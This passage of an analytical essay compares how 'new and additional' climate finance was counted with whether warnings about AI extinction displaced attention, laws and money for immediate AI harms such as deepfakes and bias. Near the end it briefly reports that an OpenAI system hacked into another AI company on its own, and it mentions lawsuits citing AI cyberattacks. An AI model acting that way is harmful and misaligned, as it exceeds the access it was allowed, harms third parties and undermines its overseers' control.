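*Seeing Double* (Hattle 2023), a report for the aid charity CARE, traces the phrase "new and additional" to 1989, when the UN General Assembly was preparing for the Rio Earth Summit. The 1992 climate convention said that rich countries should provide new and additional money to cover the "full incremental costs" of climate action. If a country needs a power station and can build a coal plant for $100 million or a wind farm with the same output for $120 million, the incremental cost of choosing wind is $20 million. If donors find that $20 million by cancelling a vaccination programme in that country, the country still bears the cost.

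In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, a total that includes private investment attracted by public money. The agreement again called for new and additional funding. Some donors have since argued that those words applied only to a smaller promise of $30 billion by 2012 in the same text. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?*, doubt this, because the two promises appear close together in the text and climate agreements had consistently attached the condition to funding since 1992. The Paris Agreement of 2015 left the phrase out and asked for "a progression beyond previous efforts", but the detailed rules of 2018 included it again.

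None of these agreements specifies what the money must be additional to. A UN committee listed eight possible definitions, but governments adopted none of them. The Center for Global Development points out that there was also no routine count of existing climate finance and no agreed way to measure it. The vagueness probably suited both sides in 2009. A strict baseline would have required most donors to raise their aid steeply, while a loose one would have made it clear to poorer countries that much of the $100 billion was aid they already received. Most donors now use their own definitions, which let them report all their climate money as new.

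### One donor, two answers

Britain reported $19.9 billion of climate finance between 2011 and 2020. Hattle used two baselines to test how much of it was additional. The first is the old UN target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Donors had already promised that much, so only climate money above it counts as additional. The second is what a country gave in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen promise. Only 5% of Britain's climate money was additional by the 0.7% baseline, but all of it was by the 2009 baseline.

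The answers differ because British aid rose from about 0.5% of national income in 2009 to 0.7% in 2013. Using the 2009 baseline means attributing the whole increase to the climate promise, although Britain was also fulfilling an aid target from 1970. Britain then kept aid at about 0.7% until 2020, while its climate finance grew from $1.75 billion to $2.56 billion a year. Climate finance was part of the 0.7%, so the displacement rate within the aid budget was about 1 in those years, yet all the climate finance counts as additional under the 2009 baseline.

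The 0.7% baseline can be just as misleading. A country that doubled its aid from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income, and spent the whole increase on climate, would score zero. Sweden scores almost 100%, but it had its own aid target of 1% of national income and might have given as much without any climate promise.

| Donor | Climate finance reported, 2011–2020 | Additional by the 0.7% baseline | Additional by the 2009 baseline |
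|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $88.6 billion | 0% | 17% |
| Germany | $63.2 billion | 3% | 85% |
| United States | $20.4 billion | 0% | 87% |
| United Kingdom | $19.9 billion | 5% | 100% |
| Sweden | $6.3 billion | 99.7% | 93% |
| Denmark | $3.0 billion | 56% | 14% |
| All 23 donors | $295.1 billion | 7% | 48% |

Denmark looks much better by the 0.7% baseline because it was already generous in 2009 and its total hardly grew afterwards.

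### How much of the money was additional?

Mitchell and colleagues asked whether total development finance had grown by as much as the climate finance donors reported. They added together aid, less generous official loans, export credits and payments to institutions such as the World Bank. The total rose from $178 billion in 2009 to $207 billion in 2018. Private investment attracted by public money added another $14.6 billion of growth, on the assumption that there had been none in 2009. Development finance had grown by $43.6 billion, while the OECD counted $78.9 billion of climate finance in 2018. The other $35.3 billion, or 45% of the climate finance, was not additional.

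This calculation treats a 2018 dollar as worth the same as a 2009 dollar. American consumer prices rose by about 17% over that period, while public development finance rose by only 16%. Mitchell and colleagues also note that at least $11 billion of the 2009 money was already for climate. Donors' other development finance came to about $143 billion in 2018, and the displacement rate depends on what that figure would have been if climate finance had not grown.

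| If every kind of finance had kept its 2009 level in | Other development finance in 2018 would have been | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| dollars | $167 billion | 0.36 |
| purchasing power | $195 billion | 0.80 |
| share of national income | slightly over $208 billion | slightly over 1 |

These rates are rough because the OECD counts what development banks lend for climate, whereas Mitchell and colleagues count what governments pay into the banks. The banks also borrow from investors, so they lend far more than governments pay in. Some climate lending may therefore have been new even though it is missing from the total. The dollar also strengthened over the period, which makes European aid look smaller.

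Donors differed widely within this total. Germany's development finance grew by $17.4 billion, more than half of the $29 billion net increase in public money. Japan reported more than $9 billion of climate finance as direct aid in 2018, but its direct aid had not grown since 2009. France reported $4 billion, but its direct aid had grown by less than $1 billion.

Studies that share a baseline can still disagree. Mitchell and colleagues found that Canada gave $5.7 billion less development finance in 2018 than in 2009, so none of its climate money could be additional. Using the same 2009 baseline, Hattle found that 89% of it was additional. The results differ because Mitchell and colleagues combined aid with export credits, while Hattle compared only aid. Export credits fell from $6.5 billion to $0.2 billion, while aid rose slightly. Hattle's comparison is probably more useful to a poor country's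 health ministry, since export credits mainly help the donor's own companies.

Hattle's totals also show how an unrelated crisis can distort comparisons with the 2009 baseline. Reported climate finance rose only from $37 billion to $38 billion between 2019 and 2020, but the amount classed as additional jumped from $17 billion to $25 billion, largely because donors had increased their aid to fight COVID-19.

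Later estimates have the same problem. One Center for Global Development calculation compares aid in 2009 and 2021. If aid is measured as a share of donors' income, there was no extra aid to pay for climate projects, so none of the climate finance that donors took from aid was additional. If it is measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, there was about $40 billion a year of extra aid, enough to make perhaps 90% of the at least $46 billion in climate finance additional. For 2022, the Center's *$100 Billion of Climate Finance Provided* estimates that at least a third of climate finance came from existing development budgets.

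### Did schools and clinics pay for it?

Hattle concludes that most climate finance came straight out of aid budgets, leaving less for health and education. Miller, Roger and colleagues (2023), in *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition*, agree that the money has not been new and additional. But they find that the increase came mainly from donors classing a larger share of their energy and transport investment as climate finance. The increase does not seem to have taken money from sectors less related to climate.

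The usual way of counting climate finance lets donors report an increase without spending more. They can count a project's full cost if climate is its main aim, and they count between 30% and 100%, depending on the donor, if climate is a secondary aim. Suppose a donor lends $500 million for a metro line every year, and one year an official records lower emissions as a secondary aim and counts 40% of the loan. Reported climate finance rises by $200 million, but no money has been taken from other aid, such as health clinics, and emissions are no lower than they would have been.

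In that example the displacement rate is undefined, because climate gained nothing and other causes lost nothing. Money that is not additional may therefore have been relabelled, or it may have been diverted from other causes. Both break a promise to countries that need help with climate change, but diversion also takes money from schools and clinics. The totals in both main studies combine relabelled and diverted money.

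Miller and colleagues' finding does not rule out that health and education budgets might have grown faster if donors had been under less pressure to report climate spending. A regression like the one Lordan and colleagues used for AIDS could test whether countries that receive more climate aid later receive less for health. Much of the statistical work on climate aid instead examines which countries receive it. A regression would also depend on how officials label projects. If they reclassified a metro line from transport to climate, climate aid would appear to displace transport aid even though the project had not changed.

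The clearest risk is to poorer countries. *The distorting effects of bilateral climate finance* finds that aid for cutting emissions goes mostly to richer developing countries that are less vulnerable to climate change, largely as loans for infrastructure, while other aid is distributed very differently. Directing emissions aid to richer countries makes sense for reducing emissions, since countries with few power stations have few emissions to cut. But if a donor moves money from general aid to solar farms, the poorest countries can lose even when spending on each sector stays the same.

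### A record total with less public money

Climate finance reached $115.9 billion in 2022, when donors first met the $100 billion goal, then $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the latest OECD figures in IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded for 3 years*. Private investment accounted for all of the growth in 2024. It rose by $7.6 billion to $30.5 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), while the total rose by only $3.9 billion, so other climate finance must have fallen by about $3.7 billion.

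Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total. In 2022 they had received $11.1 billion, nearly 10% of a smaller total.

Much of the reported money has also not reached anyone yet. In *The Climate Finance Files*, a report for the campaign group ONE, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) matched promises to payments. They traced $60.4 billion of payments in 2024, against the $101.6 billion of public finance in the OECD's figures. Of the $41 billion gap, $29 billion had been committed but not paid, and about half of that should still arrive in later years. Commitments are a poor guide to how much other spending is displaced in any one year, because a donor that promises $1 billion for a dam over ten years does not have to find it all at once.

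Development banks supplied about half of the increase that took the total past $100 billion in 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met*. Their lending can grow without an equal cut in aid because investors provide much of the money. But a poor country has to repay these loans, so they are worth less to it than the same amount in grants.

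At the COP29 summit in 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead and a wider range of sources counting towards it. They also endorsed a broader aim of $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. In 2021 aid supported roughly half of climate finance. Kenny, of the Center for Global Development, warns that if this proportion holds, the $300 billion goal would require more than all the aid available for investment in developing countries. Half the goal would be $150 billion a year, and all official aid came to only $174.3 billion in 2025. Donors are unlikely to commit that much of their aid to climate, so they will have to increase aid, rely much more on banks and private investors, or miss the goal.

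### COP31 and the next missing baseline

The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political agreement. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the text because it did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Countries also failed to decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change.

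Countries at COP31 adopted 46 other decisions, but these brought little money. They set the timetable for a two-year programme of discussions on finance, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028. Libnanews' *COP31* reports that the programme creates no new fund and sets no new amount for adaptation. Countries also agreed to move the Adaptation Fund under the Paris Agreement. Donors pledged it $50.2 million, a sixth of its annual target, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. The United States, Britain, France and Canada pledged nothing. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that a separate fund, for countries that have already suffered climate damage, had received requests for $2.8 billion.

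Negotiators had repeated the mistake of 2009 at the previous summit, in Brazil, where governments agreed to triple adaptation finance within a decade without agreeing on the amount to be tripled. Simon Mundy complained about this in a column that appeared in Arabic as *فشل «كوب 31» لم يكن بسبب الوقود الأحفوري* ("COP31's failure was not because of fossil fuels"). The target would be $60 billion if the baseline were $20 billion, but $120 billion if it were $40 billion. The failed agreement would have left the baseline open until November 2027, according to Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance by 2035*.

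### How a pandemic paid for climate policy

Domestic climate spending has been easier to expand. COVID-19 drove climate change out of the news in 2020, but it led to one of Europe's largest climate spending programmes. EU governments agreed to borrow together for a recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which eventually offered about €650 billion in grants and loans. To receive its share, each government had to submit a plan that devoted at least 37% of the money to climate aims. That minimum came to about €240 billion, and governments planned to exceed it.

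Several member states had resisted joint borrowing for years and would almost certainly not have accepted it on this scale without the pandemic, so climate policy gained from a rival emergency. Because the 37% rule applied to new money, finance ministers could comply without closing an existing programme.

Some of this spending was relabelled too. Officials counted 0%, 40% or 100% of each measure's cost as climate spending, and the EU's auditors later concluded that this overstated the total by tens of billions of euros. The fund's rules barred governments from using it to replace routine national spending, except in justified cases. But Italy used part of its loans for projects it had already planned, which mostly freed national money for other uses.

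The last payments from the fund are due by the end of December 2026, but the EU will be repaying the debt until 2058. Future budgets will have to cover both the repayments and any climate programme that governments want to keep, so the displacement rate will probably rise from near 0.

### A law that brought its own revenue

Official estimates put the climate and energy measures in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 at a little under $400 billion over ten years. Congress paired them with a minimum tax on large companies, a 1% tax on share buybacks, lower Medicare payments for drugs and stricter tax enforcement, which together were supposed to raise or save more than the whole law cost.

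The new revenue was less certain to cover the climate support than it first appeared, because most of that support came through uncapped tax credits, whose cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them. By 2024, official forecasters expected the credits to cost far more than they had first estimated, and the new revenue did not grow to match.

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed much of the climate part of the Inflation Reduction Act. The new law ended tax credits for electric cars after September 2025 and for home insulation and rooftop solar panels after December. New wind and solar farms kept their credits only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the project was running by the end of 2027. Congress also took back unspent grant money. It kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage into the 2030s, with new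 restrictions on foreign suppliers.

These cuts were expected to save roughly $500 billion over ten years, which Republicans used to offset part of the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts. In that sense, climate lost money to a competing priority. But the law still added more than $3 trillion to projected deficits, so Congress could have kept the credits by borrowing more. Congress also targeted wind, solar and electric cars, which President Trump had campaigned against, and cut support for nuclear power much less. The need for savings helps explain why Congress sought cuts, but political opposition better explains why it chose these.

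The taxes on large companies and share buybacks survived the repeal. Raising new revenue had meant that climate spending didn't have to come out of other programmes, but it didn't stop a later Congress from cutting that spending. Each law passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking a tie and no senator from the other party voting in favour.

### Rival causes and political opponents

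Climate money was most clearly additional where governments created a new source of money along with the spending, as the EU did with joint borrowing and Congress did with new taxes. It was mostly relabelled or diverted where donors counted it inside an aid budget whose size they had set for other reasons. A better definition of "additional" would have exposed this difference but not removed it. Britain could have accepted the strictest baseline in 2009 and still kept its aid at 0.7%, but it would then have had to report that it was breaking its promise.

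Public climate finance is now falling quickly. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that new pledges of public money in 2026 were more than 70% lower than the year before. Some of the lost money went to identifiable competing uses. Britain said in July that it would turn some climate grants into loans and use the savings to help pay for a cap on bus fares, according to *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026). The same article reports that Western governments were putting national security and living costs first, and does not mention competition from AI.

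Climate also lost funding to other environmental causes. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that donors pledged $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports several environmental treaties, in its smallest funding round for 20 years. The share set aside for climate fell from 16% to 9%. Climate will get about $350 million, compared with about $620 million at the old share. The difference of about $270 million will go to the facility's other work, which makes this a small but unusually clear case of related causes displacing climate.

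Shrinking aid budgets account for a larger part of the fall. Countries that have cut their aid or plan to provided 64% of direct government climate finance in 2024, according to Rivera and colleagues. The main donors' aid budgets contain climate targets, so a smaller budget usually means less for climate, as Shi (2025) points out in an assessment of aid for climate and nature. A donor that protects its climate spending has to cut health or education further, as with AIDS and malaria.

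American climate finance has depended mainly on who is president. Direct aid for climate more than tripled between 2021 and 2022, after Joe Biden took office. Carbon Brief's *Nearly a tenth of global climate finance threatened by Trump aid cuts* describes how quickly Donald Trump turned against both foreign aid and climate agreements in 2025. With more money, Britain might have paid for both the climate grants and the bus fares. In the American case the budget did not force the choice, and a larger one would probably not have brought the climate money back, because the Trump administration has abandoned the UN climate talks and is due to leave the climate convention in February 2027.

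## What happened to attention, laws and money for AI's immediate harms

The record for testing the distraction hypothesis is much shorter than the one for climate finance. It starts in spring 2023, when warnings about extinction from AI first reached a wide public. If those warnings took concern away from bias, fraud and deepfakes, then attention, laws or money for these immediate harms should have fallen afterwards, or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have.

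### A first look at the end of 2023

An AI governance researcher was the first to try to check whether attention and funding are fixed, after noticing that people on both sides kept asserting an answer without looking for evidence. He disclosed that his work was closer to the side that worries about extinction. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism.

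On policy, he cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues later did. Buolamwini herself called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and elections since June. The bills are weaker evidence than the order, since introducing one takes little effort and few become law.

Prominent critics of the warnings gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender all had sudden jumps. But users can follow both the critics and the people giving the warnings, so follower counts could rise even if people were spending less time reading about bias.

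The grants are more informative, because some went to the critics' own organisations. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so its yearly support almost quadrupled. Ford also gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. But the institute's 2021 grant from the MacArthur Foundation, $1 million over two years, was running out, and the data show no renewal. The institute's recorded support from the two funders therefore fell from about $830,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may partly date from before the warnings.

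Environmentalism was the hardest parallel to interpret. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet much environmental campaigning concerns climate change, which looks like a future danger crowding out a present one. But richer countries mostly took up climate change after getting air pollution under control, and their air has continued to improve, while air in poorer countries has not. The improvement in richer countries doesn't rule out that climate change distracted from air pollution, since their air might have improved faster without climate campaigning.

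### What Google searches can show

The search data, which began in January 2022, needed more care. A new AI product could raise searches for both extinction and bias, which would make the warnings look helpful even if they were not. The researcher therefore assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and that any other influences on them are independent of each other. In simplified form, the model is

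$$Y_t = \beta X_t + \gamma A_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is search interest in, say, algorithmic bias, $X_t$ is interest in existential risk from AI, $A_t$ is interest in AI generally, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything else. If the assumptions hold, $\beta$ is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in bias. The table gives some of his 14 estimates, in standard deviations.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
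|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

An effect of −0.3 is modest. It would move a topic from a typical week to one around the 38th percentile. Searches for copyright still rose a lot after the warnings, perhaps because general interest in AI raised them by more than the warnings lowered them.

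Only four of the 14 intervals exclude zero. Two show gains, for a critic and an organisation that journalists could quote against the warnings, and two show losses, both for topics. Perhaps the warnings made critics better known without interesting people in what the critics wanted to discuss. But the estimate for algorithmic bias is in the opposite direction, so the pattern may be due to chance.

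The researcher called this weak evidence and said his causal model was inaccurate because it probably left out other influences. Much of copyright also has nothing to do with AI. As a check, he tested whether interest in existential risk raised interest in people known for warning about it. It did for four of them, but the estimate for Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was −0.1. These figures also don't give a displacement rate, because one standard deviation may be thousands of times as many searches for copyright as for the Algorithmic Justice League.

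### Many laws on deepfakes, few on catastrophe

By late 2026 there were far more laws on AI's immediate harms. American states passed 174 laws on deepfakes between 2019 and partway through 2025, 82% of them since the start of 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025). By July 2026, 49 states had at least one, according to Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). Only three states had adopted safety rules for frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems.

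Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, became the next priority. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted two state laws on them in 2025 and 14 more in the first half of 2026, including eight in states that Republicans fully control. Most require companies to tell users they are not talking to a human, and to address dangers such as self-harm. Counts vary with the definition of a companion chatbot. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found such laws in 12 states, nine of which will not apply them until 2027.

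| | Immediate harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| US states, 2025 | Dozens of deepfake laws; chatbot laws in California and New York | Frontier-model laws in California and New York |
| US states, first half of 2026 | 14 chatbot laws; at least six on AI in health insurance | One frontier-model bill passed, in Illinois |
| US Congress | Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes | A draft bill |
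| European Union | Bans on social scoring and "nudification" apps; duties for high-risk systems postponed | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models |

The catastrophic-risk laws are also fairly light. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish how they handle risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That threshold is far below the toll of a severe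 pandemic, so even these laws are only partly about the dangers that critics call science fiction.

California and New York each passed their first frontier-model law and their first chatbot law in the same year. If the two subjects were competing for a few legislators' time, states would probably choose between them. But this doesn't prove that work on one subject helped the other, because both states are large and their legislatures have the staff to pass many technology laws.

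The surge in deepfake laws also doesn't show that extinction warnings helped. Image generators made deepfakes easy to produce at about the time the warnings began, and legislators had reason to worry about fake nude pictures of schoolgirls even without hearing about superintelligence. The numbers rule out a large fall in lawmaking on immediate harms as a whole, but not the possibility that states would have passed even more laws without the warnings.

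### The retreat from laws against bias

Adding all immediate harms together hides a serious loss in protection against algorithmic discrimination, which is when software treats people unfairly because of, for example, their race or sex. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against it in 2026. Colorado, which had passed the country's leading law on this in 2024, replaced it in 2026 with a much narrower one. The 14 chatbot laws do little for people who care mainly about bias.

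Extinction warnings probably did not cause this collapse. Colorado passed its discrimination law a year after the warnings began. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he worried that it would hamper innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that burdened the industry. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law by name but listed child safety among the subjects that states should remain free to regulate.

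If any issue took the place of bias in state legislatures, it was probably child safety. States had passed 109 AI laws by July 2026, down slightly from 121 by the same date in 2025. Since the total stayed roughly level, the growth in chatbot laws may have displaced other AI laws. A single frontier-model bill in Illinois can't have displaced much. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI without provoking the White House had a good reason to choose chatbots over bias, whatever their views on extinction risk.

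The European Union's record fits the distraction hypothesis better. Its AI Act sets rules, including rules about bias, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, however, which include a duty to assess large-scale risks, had taken effect on schedule in August 2025.

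But businesses had lobbied against the high-risk duties because of their cost, and officials had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. When the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, executives and investors were already complaining that it might stifle innovation, according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. Those complaints are enough to explain the delay without citing extinction warnings. The duties on general-purpose models also cover far fewer companies, which made them easier to keep.

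The amendment that postponed these duties also strengthened protection against one immediate harm by banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry over such images from Grok, the chatbot on X, including fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These penalties are far harsher than any in SB 53. But counting laws can miss neglect in enforcing them. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that on the first day of the ban, 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites were still accessible in the EU, and three countries had not appointed a regulator.

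Catastrophic-risk legislation could still weaken protections against immediate harms through a political bargain. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft bill that would set national rules for frontier models and, in return, override some state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) notes that the draft would leave much of the existing state law intact. If a later version overrode chatbot or deepfake laws as well, people would lose protection from immediate harms even though Congress had plenty of time to address both kinds of risk.

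### The British summit and its institute

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. In this case the warnings almost certainly prompted the summit, since the government announced it about a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

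It is less clear that work on immediate harms lost anything. Without the warnings, Britain would probably not have held an AI summit that year, so there would have been no roundtable on fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought other international and national processes could address better. The most plausible loss is the time of officials who spent the autumn preparing the summit and might otherwise have worked on those processes. The emphasis on extinction had faded by the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, which gave much more room to jobs, public services and energy use.

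The summit also produced the UK's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on catastrophic misuse and dropped bias, which looks like displacement, but it also gained a new team to work on two immediate harms, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers wanted to present Britain as friendly to AI companies and to the new American administration, which disliked talk of both bias and safety. The removal of "safety" from the name suggests that they were not yielding to people who warn about extinction.

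Immediate and catastrophic AI risks also lost their place in American federal policy together. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had covered both bias and catastrophic risk. That June, his administration took "safety" out of the name of the American AI Safety Institute too, which had received about $10 million from Congress in 2024. AIDS programs and other health aid later lost their American funding together in a similar way.

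The institutes' budgets are hard to compare with public spending on immediate harms. Data-protection, equality and consumer agencies do much of the work on those harms, and they seldom report their AI spending separately. New York has set up an office to carry out the RAISE Act, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a unit could investigate both frontier developers and deepfake sellers, and a budget line would not show how much time it spent on each.

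### Two sets of donors

On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, which included protecting rights, helping workers and holding AI companies to account. The foundations were "already investing" this money, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, and they did not say over what period they would spend it. As with climate finance, the announcement is a poor guide to how much funding grew.

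In October 2025, ten foundations, six of which had joined the earlier pledge, made a larger one of $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security. Some of it may again be existing funding under a new label, because the partners said they would invest across their existing programmes. A foundation that already supports artists, for example, can easily count a grant about AI and copyright towards the pledge. In September 2026, the coalition invited applications for $10 million in grants to community-led projects (Humanity AI, 2026).

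Money for preventing AI catastrophe has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The amounts for the funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money twice because several of the funds give to each other or share a donor.

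If Humanity AI spends evenly, it will give about $100 million a year. Safety funders expect to give more than ten times as much in 2026. A critic can fairly say that immediate harms receive a small and shrinking share of AI philanthropy. But none of Humanity AI's ten founding partners is among Manifund's safety funders. Most of the safety money comes from a few technology fortunes, especially those of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and nothing suggests that these donors would otherwise have given it to groups that campaign against biased software.

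The growth is more likely to have drawn money from other causes these donors support, such as global health. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), an analysis of giving by people and foundations in the effective altruism movement, describes a squeeze on global health funding to support AI and other long-term priorities. Its 2025 figures were rough estimates, and total giving in the movement had been falling since the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said its giving to global health and farm animal welfare was growing significantly too. If the squeeze was real, it may have eased once the donors decided to spend more overall.

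Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy work free of financial interests. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

Some money isn't clearly for either immediate harms or catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026, partly for health research and partly for the effects of AI on jobs and children's mental health, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Manifund counts an expected $250 million of the foundation's 2026 giving as AI safety, but the programme receiving that money covers young people as well as biological and cyber threats.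 By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants, so the comparison with Humanity AI is less exact than it appears from the totals.

### After Coxon's resignation

News coverage in 2026 gives critics another good example. In July, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. Although this harm had actually happened, it received only a fraction of the coverage that Coxon's resignation and extinction forecast drew in September.

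However, the order of events fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, because a resignation in September cannot have taken coverage from a hack in July. The hack would probably have received little attention anyway, since it caused no known harm to ordinary people and readers are used to news about hacking. After September, people campaigning about extinction brought the hacking incidents up again as evidence.

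In Gallup's surveys, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem, which is too few to show whether concern has moved from deepfakes to extinction. Rerunning the 2023 search model on the weeks around Coxon's resignation would give larger numbers, but the analysis would have to separate the effect of his warning from the effects of the hacks before it and the lawsuits after it.

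Those lawsuits combine complaints about immediate harms with requests for remedies that people worried about superintelligence want. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children, including by giving guidance on self-harm. In September, after the surge of attention to extinction, the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also asked for an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure its alignment with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

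On 12 November four non-profit groups went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new AI models. One of them, Public Citizen, is a consumer group that also tracks state laws on election deepfakes. Another, the Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online. The four groups' complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and company leaders' statements that AI could destroy civilisation. Groups that work on immediate harms were using extinction warnings as evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings only help the companies.

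In the same complaint, the plaintiffs say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that advancing AI models threaten to cause, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This may well be true, since a small charity has a fixed number of staff, but the plaintiffs also had a legal reason to say it. An organisation that sues under California's unfair competition law has to show that it lost money or property, and the state's courts accept diverted staff time as a loss. The plaintiffs blame the diversion on the companies' products, not on people who warn about those products.

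The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a more permanent alliance, with more than 50 member organisations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their data. Alliances like this may leave out researchers who reject the extinction warnings altogether. They also came late, so cooperation in 2026 doesn't rule out that the two sides were taking attention from each other in 2023.

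### Why the record cannot settle causation

Almost everything that could have affected attention, laws and money for AI's immediate harms changed at the same time as the warnings about catastrophic risks. The spread of ChatGPT and cheap image generators could have raised concern about immediate harms, hiding any loss caused by the warnings drawing attention away. The change of government in Washington cut support for work on bias, and that cut could be mistaken for an effect of the warnings.

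There is also no group of states to compare against, because every state legislature heard the warnings about catastrophic risk. A researcher could check whether legislatures that debated frontier-model bills then passed fewer laws on bias than similar legislatures that didn't, but the result could mislead because legislatures choose which bills to debate. California takes up more AI bills of every kind than Wyoming does, and that alone would make frontier-model bills and bias bills seem to help each other.

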